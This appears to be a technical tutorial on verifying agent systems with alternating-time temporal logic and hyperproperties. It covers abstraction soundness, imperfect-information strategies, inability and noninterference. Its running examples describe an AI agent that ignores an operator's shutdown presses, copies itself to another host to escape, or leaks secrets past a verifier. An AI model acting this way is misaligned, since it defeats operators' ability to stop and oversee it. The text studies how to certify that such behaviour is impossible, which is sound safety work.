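A model that records who controls each step is a game. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, uses games called concurrent game structures. These have labelled states, like a transition system, and a list of players. In every state, each player has at least one move. All players choose at the same time, and their combined moves determine the next state. A transition system is the special case with a single player, who picks every step.

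A game can therefore distinguish two versions of the example agent that have the same transition system, one where the operator controls the switch and one where the agent decides when to switch off. The operator can turn the agent off only in the first version.

### Strategies and what they guarantee

A strategy for a player is a rule that picks one of the player's moves after every finite history of states. Suppose the members of a group A each fix a strategy. The other players are still free, so many runs may remain possible. Alur and colleagues call these runs the outcomes, and they use them to give the ATL brackets an exact meaning:

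- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p is true if the members of A have strategies such that every outcome reaches a state where p holds.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G p is true if the members of A have strategies such that p holds at every state of every outcome.

X and U work the same way. In ATL, as in CTL, each temporal operator has its own quantifier directly in front of it. A larger logic, ATL*, allows a whole LTL formula after the brackets.

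CTL's two quantifiers are the extreme cases. If the set of players A is empty, no strategies are fixed and the outcomes are all the runs, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ means the same as CTL's A ("along all runs"). If the set contains every player, their strategies together leave a single run, so ⟨⟨everyone⟩⟩ means the same as CTL's E ("along some run").

The players move simultaneously, but A's strategies must work against every move the others could make, including moves they would choose only by luck. The definition is therefore as strict as if the others saw A's moves before choosing their own.

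### A shutdown game

Now take a game with one working state, called "soft" because its off switch is software that works only if the agent honors it. The operator can press the switch or wait, and the agent can listen or ignore it.

| | Agent listens | Agent ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Operator presses | off | still working |
| Operator waits | still working | still working |

Once the agent is off, it stays off. In the state "soft", these formulas have the following values:

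| Formula | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EF off, or ⟨⟨operator, agent⟩⟩F off | true | the operator presses and the agent listens |
| AF off, or ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F off | false | the operator may wait forever |
| ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off | false | the agent may ignore every press |
| ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F off | false | the operator may never press |
| ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩G working | true | the agent ignores every press |

A verifier who checks only AG EF off would approve this system, although the agent can keep itself running indefinitely. Alur and colleagues found the same gap in a requirement on the memory system of a multiprocessor computer. The system's verifiers wanted no processor to be permanently blocked from a memory cell, and they wrote AG(EF read ∧ EF write). That formula is true even if a processor can read only when all the others cooperate, which Alur and colleagues call "collaborative possibility". Their replacement,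 AG(⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F write), requires that processor a can get access whatever the others do. They call this "adversarial possibility".

Adding components also preserves adversarial possibility. If a component a satisfies ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p on its own, against an environment that may do anything, then so does any larger system that contains it, because a's strategy already works against everything the new parts might do. Adding components can make EF p false, because a new part may not take the steps needed to reach p.

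To check ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off, a program marks the states that are off. It then marks every state where the operator has a move that leads to a marked state whatever the others do, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the shutdown game it marks only the off state, because each press may coincide with an "ignore". The running time is proportional to the size of the game times the length of the formula, but the size includes every combination of moves. Ten players with three moves each have 59,049 combinations in a single state.

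A fairness assumption can change the answer. Suppose the agent always eventually listens to the operator again. An operator who holds the button down then succeeds, but one who presses it only now and then may fail, because the agent could listen only between presses. Alur and colleagues use such an assumption for a message protocol, where they assume that the network won't keep returning wrong acknowledgments forever. That is reasonable for a network, but a verifier who assumes it of an agent that may resist shutdown is assuming most of what they set out to prove.

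### How a careless abstraction invents an ability

Suppose the agent may also start in a second state, "hard", where the switch cuts the power and a press always works.

| State | Possible next states if the operator presses | Possible next states if the operator waits |
|---|---|---|
| soft | soft, off | soft |
| hard | off | hard |

The states "hard" and "soft" both have the label "working", so an abstraction by status puts them in one group. An ordinary over-approximation lets a group do whatever at least one of its members can do. In "hard" the operator has a press that can only lead to "off", so the group gets such a press too. ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off is then true of the abstraction, and the verifier certifies a power that the operator lacks in "soft".

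The operator's moves need the opposite rule. The operator may have a move from the group only if there is a matching move in every member, and its results must include every result it could have in any member. Here a press from the group can lead to "off" or back to the group, and the agent decides which, so ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off is false of this abstraction, as it should be. If the developers install a power switch for "soft" as well, a press leads only to "off" in both members, and the same two-state abstraction certifies the requirement.

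A verifier can also make a mistake by omitting some of the agent's possible moves. If the agent never ignored the button in testing, the verifier might leave "ignore" out of the model. Every press then works in the model, whatever the real agent does. To certify that a party can do something, the abstraction has to under-approximate that party's moves and over-approximate everyone else's.

### Alternating simulation

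Alur, Henzinger, Kupferman and Vardi made this rule precise in *Alternating refinement relations* (1998). Let M again be the real system and M′ the abstraction, and make some of their states partners. The definition in Chatterjee, Chaubal and Kamath (2012), in *Faster Algorithms for Alternating Refinement Relations*, amounts to the following. An alternating simulation for a party A keeps the first two conditions of ordinary simulation, on starting states and labels, but has a different third condition:

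3. whenever s and s′ are partners, then for every move of A at s′ there is a move of A at s such that, for every reply of the others at s, there is a reply of the others at s′ that makes the two next states partners again.

*Relating Alternating Relations for Conformance and Refinement* (Janssen, Vaandrager and Tretmans, 2019) explains the third condition as a game of four moves between an antagonist and a protagonist. The antagonist picks a move for A in the abstraction, and the protagonist matches it in the real system. The antagonist then picks a reply for the other parties in the real system, and the protagonist matches that in the abstraction. The relation holds if the protagonist can always keep matching the antagonist's moves.

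Playing this game on the careless abstraction exposes the error. The antagonist picks the press that always works. In "soft" the protagonist can only answer with the ordinary press, and the antagonist has the agent ignore it. The real system is then still working, but every reply in the abstraction leads to "off", so the protagonist loses.

Ordinary simulation requires the abstraction to match the real system's steps, whereas this relation requires the real party A to match the abstract party's moves. A is therefore at least as powerful in reality as in the abstraction. The two simpler relations are special cases. If A has no choices anywhere, condition 3 requires the abstraction to match every real step, which is ordinary simulation. If nobody except A has choices, it requires the real system to match every abstract step, so the abstract steps are must steps.

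Here is why abilities carry over. Suppose A has a strategy in M′ that forces p. In the real system, A keeps track of a partner state in M′. At each step A looks up the abstract strategy's move and plays the matching real one. The others reply, and by condition 3 some abstract reply leads to a partner of the new state, so A updates the partner and continues. The abstract states that A tracks form an outcome of the abstract strategy, so p eventually holds there. Partners have the same labels, so p holds in the real run too. ∎

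The same argument covers every ATL* formula whose only quantifier is ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ and in which ¬ appears only in front of labels. For finite systems, the converse also holds. If every such formula true of M′ is also true of M, an alternating simulation exists, so no more permissive relation preserves all these formulas.

AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off is not one of these formulas, because AG means ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G. Suppose a verifier models the example agent but leaves out the operator's option to wait. The operator then flips the switch at w2 and the agent goes off, so AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off is true in the model. Alternating simulation allows a model to leave out an operator's move, but the real operator may wait while the agent moves to the remote host. The partnership therefore has to be an ordinary simulation as well. As with may and must steps, a verifier records both every step that could happen, for AG, and the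 moves that the operator has in every member of a group, for ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩. With both records, the four-state abstraction certifies AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off for the repaired agent, provided that the operator controls the new steps from r and e to "off".

Namjoshi uses a related idea for ordinary branching-time requirements. The method combines the program and the requirement into one system with AND states, where every next step must succeed, and OR states, where only one must. It then adds steps at the AND states and removes them at the OR states. Whenever a program meets a requirement, some finite abstraction of this kind can show it.

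A computer can check alternating simulation in polynomial time. Chatterjee and colleagues reduced the time from (n·m)² to m², up to a constant factor, where n is the number of states and m the size of the transition relation. For a system with a thousand states, that saves a factor of about a million. An alternative called alternating trace containment compares whole strategies instead of matching moves one by one. It accepts some abstractions that alternating simulation rejects, but checking it is EXPTIME-complete according to the published abstract of the 1998 paper. (Another copy of the abstract gives 2EXPTIME.)

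All of these checks need a model of the real system. Janssen and colleagues point out that it is hard to design a realistic black-box test that would reveal a failure of alternating simulation. They propose a weaker relation, based on the inputs that a system refuses. A system conforms to its model if it produces only outputs that the model allows and never refuses an input that the model accepts. The same history may lead to several states, so the model counts as accepting an input only if all of those states accept it. For shutdown, the model would always accept the shutdown command, and a tester would try the command after many different histories. A single refusal proves that the system doesn't conform, but even a long series of accepted commands doesn't prove that the system will accept the next one.

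### Operators who cannot see the whole state

ATL as defined so far lets a strategy depend on the full state, including facts the player cannot observe. Suppose an agent runs either on the local machine or on a remote host, and the operator's screen shows only "working". The panel has one off button for each location, and pressing the wrong one locks the panel permanently. The formula ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off is true in both states, because each state has a button that works, but the operator has to guess which one it is.

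The remedy is to allow only uniform strategies, which pick the same move in any two situations that the player cannot tell apart. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski, 2017) writes ability with this restriction as ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ir and ability without it as ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Ir. It describes the unrestricted version as what A might bring about "if allowed to make lucky guesses along the way".

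Even when strategies must be uniform, logicians distinguish two readings of ability. The objective reading requires the strategy to work only from the actual state. If the agent is on the local machine, the operator has objective ability, because "press the local button" is uniform and works. The subjective reading requires the strategy to work from every state the operator considers possible, and the operator lacks this kind of ability. Subjective ability is the natural choice for shutdown, because an operator needs to know which button to press.

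For groups, even the subjective reading can be too weak. *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* (Belardinelli, Dima and colleagues, 2020) describes two people who have to meet. One doesn't know whether she is in London or Paris, and the other doesn't know whether it is summer or winter time. In one possible situation, each of them knows that a certain joint plan would succeed. But the first person also considers it possible that they are in a situation where the second would risk missing the meeting by following that plan, and so might not follow it. The paper therefore requires the plan's success to be common knowledge in the group. The same problem could arise for a shutdown that needs two people to act together.

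What an operator can bring about also depends on memory. If a wrong press did nothing instead of locking the panel, an operator who remembers could press one button and then the other. An operator without memory would have to do the same thing every time the screen showed "working", and would fail in one of the two places.

Verification is much harder when strategies can use memory. Alur and colleagues showed that checking ATL is undecidable in general when players have only partial information, but found a special case that takes exponential time. Belardinelli and colleagues show how to turn any Turing machine into a game in which two players can avoid an error state exactly when the machine halts, so a general checker would solve the halting problem. They also proved that no algorithm can always tell whether two finite games are equivalent in the sense that suits these strategies, so whether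 an abstraction is exact is undecidable too. Without memory, the problem is decidable but still Δ₂ᴾ-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a polynomial-time program can solve with access to a solver for NP problems.

Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski get around this by computing bounds. For the upper bound, they drop uniformity and check whether the operator could succeed with full information. If it couldn't, the real operator can't succeed either. A lower bound is harder to find. The obvious method marks the goal states and works backwards through single uniform moves, but it can report an ability that doesn't exist and miss one that does. For a single player, a sound version starts only from states where the player knows that the goal holds. It then adds a state if a single move leads to marked states from every state the player can't tell apart from it. For larger groups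 this is still unsound, so they had to change the meaning of a single step.

On the two-button panel, the upper bound is "yes" and the lower bound is "no", so the bounds don't settle the question. If the developers add an emergency button that works in both places, the lower bound becomes "yes", which certifies the operator's ability. A useful rule for designers is to give the operator a control that works in every situation the operator might confuse with the present one.

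Abstractions can also give the answers "yes", "no" and "unknown". In *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues, 2023), formulas can have more than two truth values, and may/must abstraction is a special case. A coarse model can produce the value "unknown", and sensors that disagree can produce "inconsistent". The computation needed for checking grows only in proportion to the number of truth values, and the results also cover players with limited information.

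### What current tools can handle

Checking ATL* is 2EXPTIME-complete, much harder than checking ATL, because a whole LTL formula may follow the brackets. *ATL*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents the first tool made for it and compares the tool with an existing checker for a more general logic, on a scheduling problem in which several processes share a resource. With six processes, where the model has only 257 states, the existing checker took 60,851 seconds (almost 17 hours) and ATL*AS took 21.4 seconds.

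The tool is faster still on games that end. For a simple counter game, the version that lists states one by one took over 27 hours for nearly 500,000 states, while the version that stores sets of states compactly handled more than three million in under an hour and a half.

They also modelled an attack on five servers. One attacker faces two automated defenders, which share a budget for actions such as monitoring a server or restoring it. For a model with over a million states, the tool decided in under an hour whether the attacker could end up in control of the first server. It also found the smallest budget with which the defenders can guarantee that the attacker doesn't control this server at the end of a ten-step attack. That budget was between 10 and 14 units, depending on how the defenders turn evidence into suspicion.

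Defenders in this scenario can't see what the attacker does. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli approximate this by letting defenders take only actions that their current level of suspicion permits. The defenders' choice among those actions can still depend on facts they haven't observed, so real defenders might need a larger budget. The approximation is harmless for questions about what the attacker cannot do, because an attacker who fails with full information would also fail with less.

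Measuring difficulty against the number of states can hide how hard these problems are, because engineers write short descriptions that can stand for exponentially many states. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) measures it against the length of the description instead. For players with full information, verifying ATL requirements then goes from polynomial time to EXP-complete. For players with limited information and no memory, verifying either ATL or ATL* requirements is Pᴺᴱˣᴾ-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a polynomial-time program can solve with access to a solver for problems in NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP.

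He and colleagues thereby corrected an earlier result, which had placed these problems in NEXP. A NEXP program can show that a party can do something by guessing a strategy and checking that it works. NEXP seems too small because showing that a party cannot do something would require ruling out every strategy, and no known method does that within NEXP.

### Requirements that an agent cannot do something

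Many safety requirements concern what an agent cannot do. Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues observe that functional requirements often concern what authorized users can achieve, and security requirements what unauthorized users cannot. *A Logic of Inability* (Wang 2026) studies inability in single-step games. Its inability operator means only that a group cannot ensure a goal, written ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩X p, so ATL can already express it. The operator's value lies in the laws Wang proves about it, several of which are counterintuitive.

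If one side cannot ensure an outcome, the other side may still be unable to prevent it. Suppose an agent tries to copy itself to one of two hosts while the operator, at the same moment, blocks one of them. The agent cannot ensure its escape, because the operator may block the host it picks, and the operator cannot ensure that the agent stays, because the agent may pick the other host. Wang's example is matching pennies, a game with the same structure.

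The gap becomes serious when the game repeats. If the agent can retry after each failure, ¬⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F escaped remains true, since the operator might block the right host every time. Yet an agent that chooses at random escapes within ten tries with 99.9% probability. The requirement that protects the operator is ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G ¬escaped, which is false here. The two formulas agree if the players take turns and see everything, because one side then always has a winning strategy, a result Chatterjee and colleagues also use.

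An agent that needs help to do something is also "unable" to do it in Wang's sense. If an agent can send out a stolen file only when a user clicks a link, it cannot ensure the leak, but the leak can still happen. The verifier should therefore include the user in the group and require ¬⟨⟨agent, user⟩⟩F leaked. Wang proves that if a group cannot ensure something, no part of the group can, so proving this requirement also shows that the agent cannot ensure the leak alone.

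A group of agents can sometimes ensure an outcome that no member can ensure alone. In Wang's example, two players reach the goal if and only if both choose the same particular action. Testing each agent separately would miss this kind of joint ability, for instance if each agent held half of a password.

The verifier's wording of the goal also matters. An agent that cannot ensure that "the backups and the logs are gone" may still be able to delete the backups. An agent may also be able to ensure that server 1 or server 2 fails without being able to ensure that a particular one fails. Wang calls this coarse-grained control. A verifier should therefore prove inability for the weakest goal that would still be harmful, which in the server example is "server 1 or server 2 fails", because inability then follows for every stronger goal.

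To certify that an agent cannot bring something about, the verifier reverses the roles in alternating simulation, so that the agent is at least as powerful in the abstraction as in reality. The abstraction must include all the agent's real moves and may add others, but it may give the other parties only replies they really have. If the group includes every party, there are no other replies to consider. Wang proves that anything all parties together cannot ensure is impossible, so over many steps the requirement becomes AG ¬leaked, which an ordinary over-approximation certifies. In either case, the proof is invalid if the model omits a tool that the agent can call.

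## Requirements that compare runs: information flow and equal treatment

AG ¬leaked rules out one kind of event, such as sending a stolen file, but a secret can also get out without such an event. Suppose the example agent's last item is sometimes confidential, the agent moves to the remote host exactly when the item is confidential, and an outsider can see the move. The outsider then learns whether the item was confidential, although the agent never sent anything about it. We can't prove this leak from a single run; we have to compare runs with a confidential item to runs without one.

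Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on a system's whole set of runs a hyperproperty. An ordinary requirement on runs is a set of acceptable runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by the set of its runs.

### Writing a comparison as a formula

CTL* can quantify over runs, but its formulas refer to only one run at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL, a logic in which runs have names. ∀π means "for every run π", and ∃π means "for at least one run π". A subscript shows which run a label belongs to, so accept_π means "accept" is true in the current state of π. The temporal operators move along all the named runs together, one state at a time.

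A simple form of noninterference is

∀π ∀π′ (in_π = in_π′ ⇒ G (out_π = out_π′))

Here "in" stands for the public inputs at the start and "out" for the public outputs, meaning everything an outsider can see. Any two runs that start with the same public inputs must have the same public outputs at every step. The two runs may have different secrets, so the formula is true only if the secret doesn't affect what the outsider sees. If public inputs also arrive later, the outputs must agree until the inputs first differ, which is written (out_π = out_π′) W (in_π ≠ in_π′).

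This formula is too strict for an agent that makes random choices unrelated to any secret. If the agent opens its messages with "Hello" or "Hi" at random, two runs with the same inputs can have different outputs, although the greeting reveals nothing. Generalized noninterference accepts such an agent:

∀π ∀π′ ∃π″ G (secret_π″ = secret_π ∧ in_π″ = in_π′ ∧ out_π″ = out_π′)

For any two runs π and π′, the system must have a third run π″ with the secret of π and the public inputs and outputs of π′. Anything the outsider sees is then compatible with every possible secret. The greeting agent meets this requirement because it can say "Hi" whatever the secret is.

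Some systems have to reveal something, as a password checker must reveal whether the password is correct. Clarkson and colleagues allow this by comparing only pairs of runs in which the password is correct in both or wrong in both. They can also limit how much a system reveals. For a deterministic system whose possible secrets are all equally likely, "the output reveals at most n bits" means that no 2ⁿ + 1 runs with the same public inputs all have different public outputs. To check a limit of one bit, the verifier looks for three such runs.

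### A model that passes and a system that leaks

Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that holds one secret bit. It may output 0, output 1 or output the secret, and nothing determines which. The requirement is that the possible outputs do not depend on the secret. Compare it with a system that always outputs the secret:

| Secret | Possible outputs of the permissive system | Possible outputs of the system that always outputs the secret |
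|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |

The permissive system meets the requirement, while the leaking system reveals its secret every time. Yet every run of the leaking system is also a run of the permissive one, so it refines the permissive system. This is called the refinement paradox. A programmer who starts from a secure specification and only fills in the choices it leaves open can end up with an insecure program.

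A verifier faces the same problem when the permissive system is the abstraction and the leaking one is the real system. The abstraction meets the requirement and allows every run of the real system, as an over-approximation should, but the real system leaks everything.

The example agent shows how easily a model can satisfy generalized noninterference when the real agent leaks a secret. Suppose its transition system has a label "confidential" that is true or false from the start and never changes. The model allows the steps from w1 to d, r and o in either case, so it satisfies generalized noninterference. But it also allows every run of an agent that moves to the remote host exactly when the item is confidential, and whose moves therefore reveal the label. The problem is worse when the agent contains a language model, which is usually modeled as a component that could give any answer. Every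 message is then possible with every secret, so the model satisfies generalized noninterference even if the real agent posts its user's password.

The formula with two ∀ quantifiers avoids this error. The permissive system outputs 0 on one run and 1 on another with the same public inputs, so it violates the formula, and the verifier correctly gets no certificate in this case.

### Which comparisons carry over

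A requirement is subset-closed if any system that meets it still meets it after some of the system's runs are removed. An over-approximation can certify exactly the subset-closed requirements, provided it records every label the requirement mentions.

To see this, suppose that a subset-closed requirement is true of the abstraction. The real system has some or all of the abstraction's runs and no others, so the requirement is true of the real system too. Now suppose that a requirement is not subset-closed. Then some system T meets it, while some system T′ with only part of T's runs does not. T is an over-approximation of T′, so a verifier who checked T would wrongly certify T′. ∎

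Every ordinary requirement on runs is subset-closed, because removing runs can't add an unacceptable one. Every HyperLTL formula whose only quantifiers are ∀ is also subset-closed. If a system satisfies such a formula, every combination of its runs complies, and removing runs can't add a new combination.

Clarkson and Schneider also extend safety to requirements that compare runs. A requirement is a safety hyperproperty, or hypersafety, if every system that violates it has a finite set of finite beginnings of runs that proves the violation, meaning that any other system with the same beginnings also violates it. If k beginnings are always enough, the requirement is k-safety. Ordinary safety is 1-safety. The ∀∀ form of noninterference is 2-safety, since two beginnings with the same public inputs and different outputs prove a leak.

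Higher values of k matter when a secret can leak in pieces. Suppose a system splits a password into k parts, all of which are needed to reconstruct it, and may output one part in each run. The requirement that the system never output all k parts across its runs is a k-safety property. Someone who reads an agent's conversations one at a time could miss such a leak.

Hypersafety requirements are always subset-closed. Suppose that a system T meets one and that T′, which has only part of T's runs, does not. Then T′ has a finite set of beginnings that proves the violation. T has all the runs of T′, so it has the same beginnings and violates the requirement as well, which contradicts the assumption. ∎

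The converse is false. "Every request eventually gets a response" is subset-closed, but no finite set of beginnings proves a violation.

Generalized noninterference is not subset-closed because it requires certain runs to exist. In the table above, the permissive system has four combinations of secret and output. Removing the two in which they differ leaves the system that always outputs the secret, which violates the requirement. No amount of observation can prove a violation either, because Clarkson and Schneider show that any finite set of observed beginnings can be extended to a system that meets such a requirement by adding the missing runs. A tester who sees the output match the secret a thousand times has strong statistical evidence of a leak, but the other outputs may still be possible.

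Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, find the same boundary by looking at the quantifiers in the formulas. Refinement preserves a comparison whose quantifiers are all ∀. If the comparison also requires a run to exist, they conclude in general only that it carries over between systems with the same runs. A verifier can sometimes use this result, as with Grumberg's counting program, whose abstraction into even and odd numbers adds no runs. The criterion also explains the trouble with AG EF off, which contains an ∃ when written as a comparison of runs.

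Lamport and Schneider also warn that noninterference may hold for a model but fail for the more detailed real system. Suppose that the model describes the characters on a screen, while the real system displays pixels. Even if one translates each picture into characters and proves noninterference for the characters, the pixels might still vary with the secret. Likewise, if a model records only that an agent sent an email, a proof about the model doesn't cover the email's wording. The labels must distinguish everything that the outsider can distinguish.

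### Equal treatment of two applicants

Suppose that an agent screens job applications and that each run deals with one applicant. One meaning of equal treatment is that two applicants who are alike except for a protected attribute, such as sex, get the same decision:

∀π ∀π′ (file_π = file_π′ ⇒ G ¬(accept_π ∧ reject_π′))

Here an applicant's "file" is everything in the application except the protected attribute. If two applicants with the same file get different decisions, both decisions are visible after finitely many steps. Because decisions are final, the finite prefixes of the two runs up to that point prove a violation. The requirement is therefore a 2-safety property, and an over-approximation can certify it.

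Suppose a rule accepts everyone who scores at least 60 out of 100. An abstraction can drop the protected attribute and keep only two groups of scores, "below 60" and "60 or more". Any two applicants in the same group then get the same decision. Applicants with the same score always fall in the same group, so the certificate also holds for the actual rule. The check covers more pairs than necessary, such as scores of 61 and 95, which is harmless. Leaving out a pair that the requirement covers would make the certificate unsound.

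If the rule gives one sex five extra points, the group "below 60" contains applicants with 57 points, and the agent accepts or rejects them depending on their sex. The formula fails on the abstraction, and comparing two applicants with 57 points, one of each sex, confirms that the violation is real. The abstraction can also raise a false alarm. If the rule instead accepts everyone with at least 50 points, the group "below 60" still contains both decisions, but splitting it at 50 removes the alarm.

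Equal treatment is harder to certify when a language model makes the decision. If the verifier's abstraction allows the language model to give any answer, the formula is false. Removing the protected attribute from the input is not enough, because the language model may give different answers to the same text. If the developers also make its answers reproducible, the verifier can assume that equal inputs get equal answers, and the requirement follows from how the software builds the input. The certificate covers only applicants with identical files. The file includes details such as a first name or a school that can reveal the protected attribute, so the agent may still treat applicants differently because of that attribute.

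### Equal approval rates

Another meaning of equal treatment is that the approval rates of two groups differ by at most 0.05. Suppose there are 200 applicants, 100 in each group, and the abstraction lets the agent approve or reject each of them. It then has two runs for every applicant. The real agent makes one decision for each:

| | Approving runs, group 1 | Approving runs, group 2 | Gap between the rates |
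|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0 |
| Real agent | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.30 |

The real agent's 200 runs are all among the abstraction's 400, but the agent's gap is six times the limit. We would learn no more about the agent from a bad result on the abstraction, because removing runs can also shrink a gap.

Clarkson and Schneider's requirement on the mean response time over all executions behaves the same way. The earlier system with 99 fast executions and one slow one has a mean of about 0.7 seconds, but a refinement that keeps only the slow execution has a mean of 20 seconds. By contrast, they point out that a limit on the longest response time in each execution is a safety requirement.

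A verifier can make a similar change to the approval requirement by letting one run cover the whole batch of 200 applicants. The requirement becomes G (batch_done ⇒ gap ≤ 0.05), which is an ordinary safety property. The permissive model now fails it, as it should, because one of its runs approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 2. The developers can enforce the requirement with ordinary software that computes the gap before releasing any decisions and passes the batch to a person if the gap exceeds 0.05.

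The two meanings of equal treatment are independent. If 50 applicants in group 1 and 20 in group 2 score at least 60, a rule that accepts all of these applicants and no others gives applicants who are alike the same decision, but the groups' acceptance rates differ by 0.30.

If the language model approves the same applicant on some occasions and not others, the expected approval rate depends on probabilities, which a transition system doesn't record. Lamport and Schneider's method doesn't cover requirements on such rates, because they need a probability measure on the runs.

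### Checking several runs at once

The standard method for requirements with only ∀ is self-composition, which places copies of the system side by side. A state of the combined system consists of one state for each copy, and a run consists of one run for each copy. Clarkson and Schneider proved that every k-safety requirement on a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety requirement on k copies of it. For noninterference, the verifier starts two copies with equal public inputs and arbitrary secrets, and checks AG (out₁ = out₂).

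The methods for ordinary safety then apply, including over-approximation and counterexample-guided refinement. The abstraction usually has to record how the copies relate. If it records only that a variable x is positive in both copies, that isn't enough to prove that x has the same value in both.

The copies don't affect one another, so the verifier may let them take turns in any order, but some orders make the proof simpler. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2022) compares two programs that produce the same output, although one runs its inner loop twice as often as the other. If that program takes two rounds for each round of the other, the proof needs only the simple relation y₁ = 2y₂. Running the copies strictly in step, or one after the other, would require more complicated relations. The paper's method treats the choice of which copy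 moves next as a game and searches for a good order automatically.

Two copies of a system with a million states have up to a trillion combined states. Storing sets of states compactly helps here too. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2023) report in *AutoHyper* that the tool MCHyper can check requirements whose quantifiers are all of one kind on circuits with thousands of one-bit latches.

HyperLTL is limited because it compares runs step by step. If an agent makes one extra tool call in some runs and then sends the same message one step later, the ∀∀ formula is false, even if the outsider doesn't notice the delay. A variant of the logic lets each run pause so that the outputs line up, but Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025) note in *Verifying Asynchronous Hyperproperties in Reactive Systems* that checking it is undecidable even for systems with finitely many states. They offer a sound method, but it can't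 settle every case. Ignoring delays is only safe if the outsider can't measure them. Clarkson and colleagues describe a program that counts a secret number down to zero, so its running time reveals the number.

### Finding the run that has to exist

Self-composition isn't enough to verify generalized noninterference, because the verifier has to find a third run for each pair of runs. For a finite system, one complete method is to build an automaton that accepts exactly the pairs for which a third run exists, then check that it accepts every pair the system can produce. This check is PSPACE-complete in the size of the automata. A formula with k switches between ∀ and ∃ takes k-fold exponential time. Beutner and Finkbeiner's AutoHyper implements this approach for all HyperLTL formulas.

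Solving a game between a refuter and a verifier takes less computation. The refuter builds the runs under ∀ one step at a time, and the verifier answers each step by extending the run under ∃. If the verifier has a winning strategy, the requirement is true, because the strategy produces a suitable run whatever the refuter does. For finite systems, a computer can solve this game in polynomial time.

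The verifier can lose the game even when the requirement is true, because it sees only the refuter's moves so far. *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2022) gives the example of a program that picks one of two branches and then reads a secret bit. One branch outputs the secret and the other outputs its opposite. Either output is possible with either secret, so the program meets generalized noninterference. But the verifier has to pick the branch before knowing which secret and output the third run must have.

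The remedy is to give the verifier prophecies, which are yes-or-no facts about the refuter's future steps. Two are enough here, namely whether the next output is 1 and whether the next secret is 1. Beutner and Finkbeiner proved that finitely many prophecies are enough for any finite-state system and ∀∃ formula. Their program constructs the prophecies automatically but so far handles only small systems.

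The game can also be played on an abstraction that groups states by a few chosen facts. As with the operator's moves in the shutdown game, the verifier may then commit to reaching certain groups only if a real step leads there from every state in the current group, whatever the refuter does. Beutner and Finkbeiner's paper on software verification uses this rule on a program with a secret number h and a public number l. If h is greater than l, the program outputs l plus any natural number. Otherwise it picks any natural number and outputs the larger of that number and l. In both cases the possible outputs are all the numbers from l upward, so the output reveals nothing about h. An over-approximation can't certify this, because the proof requires that the program really can produce these outputs.

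For formulas where ∃ comes before ∀, the simple game can be won even though the system violates the formula. For example, a system that can produce every sequence of 0s and 1s fails the requirement that there is a run π which copies every other run π′ with a delay of one step, because one run can't copy two different ones. But a player who builds π step by step while watching π′ can copy it and win the game. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information*, solve this by giving each run its own player, who sees only the runs named earlier in the formula. The player who builds π then can't see π′, and so can't copy it.

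Games in which several players have partial information are undecidable in general, as with ATL, but the games used here are decidable because each player sees everything that the players before it can see. The method works for formulas with any order of quantifiers, including formulas about what an agent knows. It always finds a proof for true formulas in which all the ∃ come before all the ∀, but for other orders it may need prophecies.

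For a language-model agent, these methods would require a proof that the model can produce each of its messages whatever the secret is. Nobody can give such a proof for the messages that matter, and it would give little protection. An agent that outputs its secret bit with probability 0.999 and the opposite bit otherwise satisfies generalized noninterference, since both outputs are always possible. Protecting the secret requires comparing the probability of each output across different values of the secret.

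### A noninterference theorem for agent programs

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove such a requirement for every program in LLMbda, a language they designed for writing agents. An LLMbda program can send text to a language model, run the reply if it is code, and copy or clear the conversation. Every value carries a label, such as "secret" or "untrusted". Anything the program computes from the value inherits the label, and so does the conversation when the program sends the value to the model. The program can check a label before a sensitive action and stop if the label isn't acceptable.

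The theorem compares two starting points that differ only in values an observer may not see. If the program always finishes, the observer sees the same results with the same probabilities from both. If it sometimes runs forever or gets stuck, the two sets of probabilities only have to be compatible, meaning that some third set, with a total of at most 1, is at least as high for every result. Here is an example in which the observer sees "yes", "no" or nothing:

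| | "Yes" | "No" | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret is 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Secret is 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Lowest values above both | 0.5 | 0.4 | – |

The last row sums to 0.9, so the two distributions are compatible. For the agent that outputs its secret with probability 0.999, the last row would sum to 1.998, so the theorem rules this agent out. The theorem also applies to protecting trusted results from untrusted text, which matters for prompt injection, an attack in which the agent obeys instructions hidden in something it reads.

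The proof uses a kind of over-approximation. Garby and colleagues define a second way to execute any program, which skips each computation as soon as its label becomes invisible to the observer and substitutes a dummy value. This version never uses the secret, so it behaves the same from both starting points. It also produces every visible result at least as often as the real program does, because it can't get stuck in the parts it skips. Its probabilities are therefore the third set the theorem requires.

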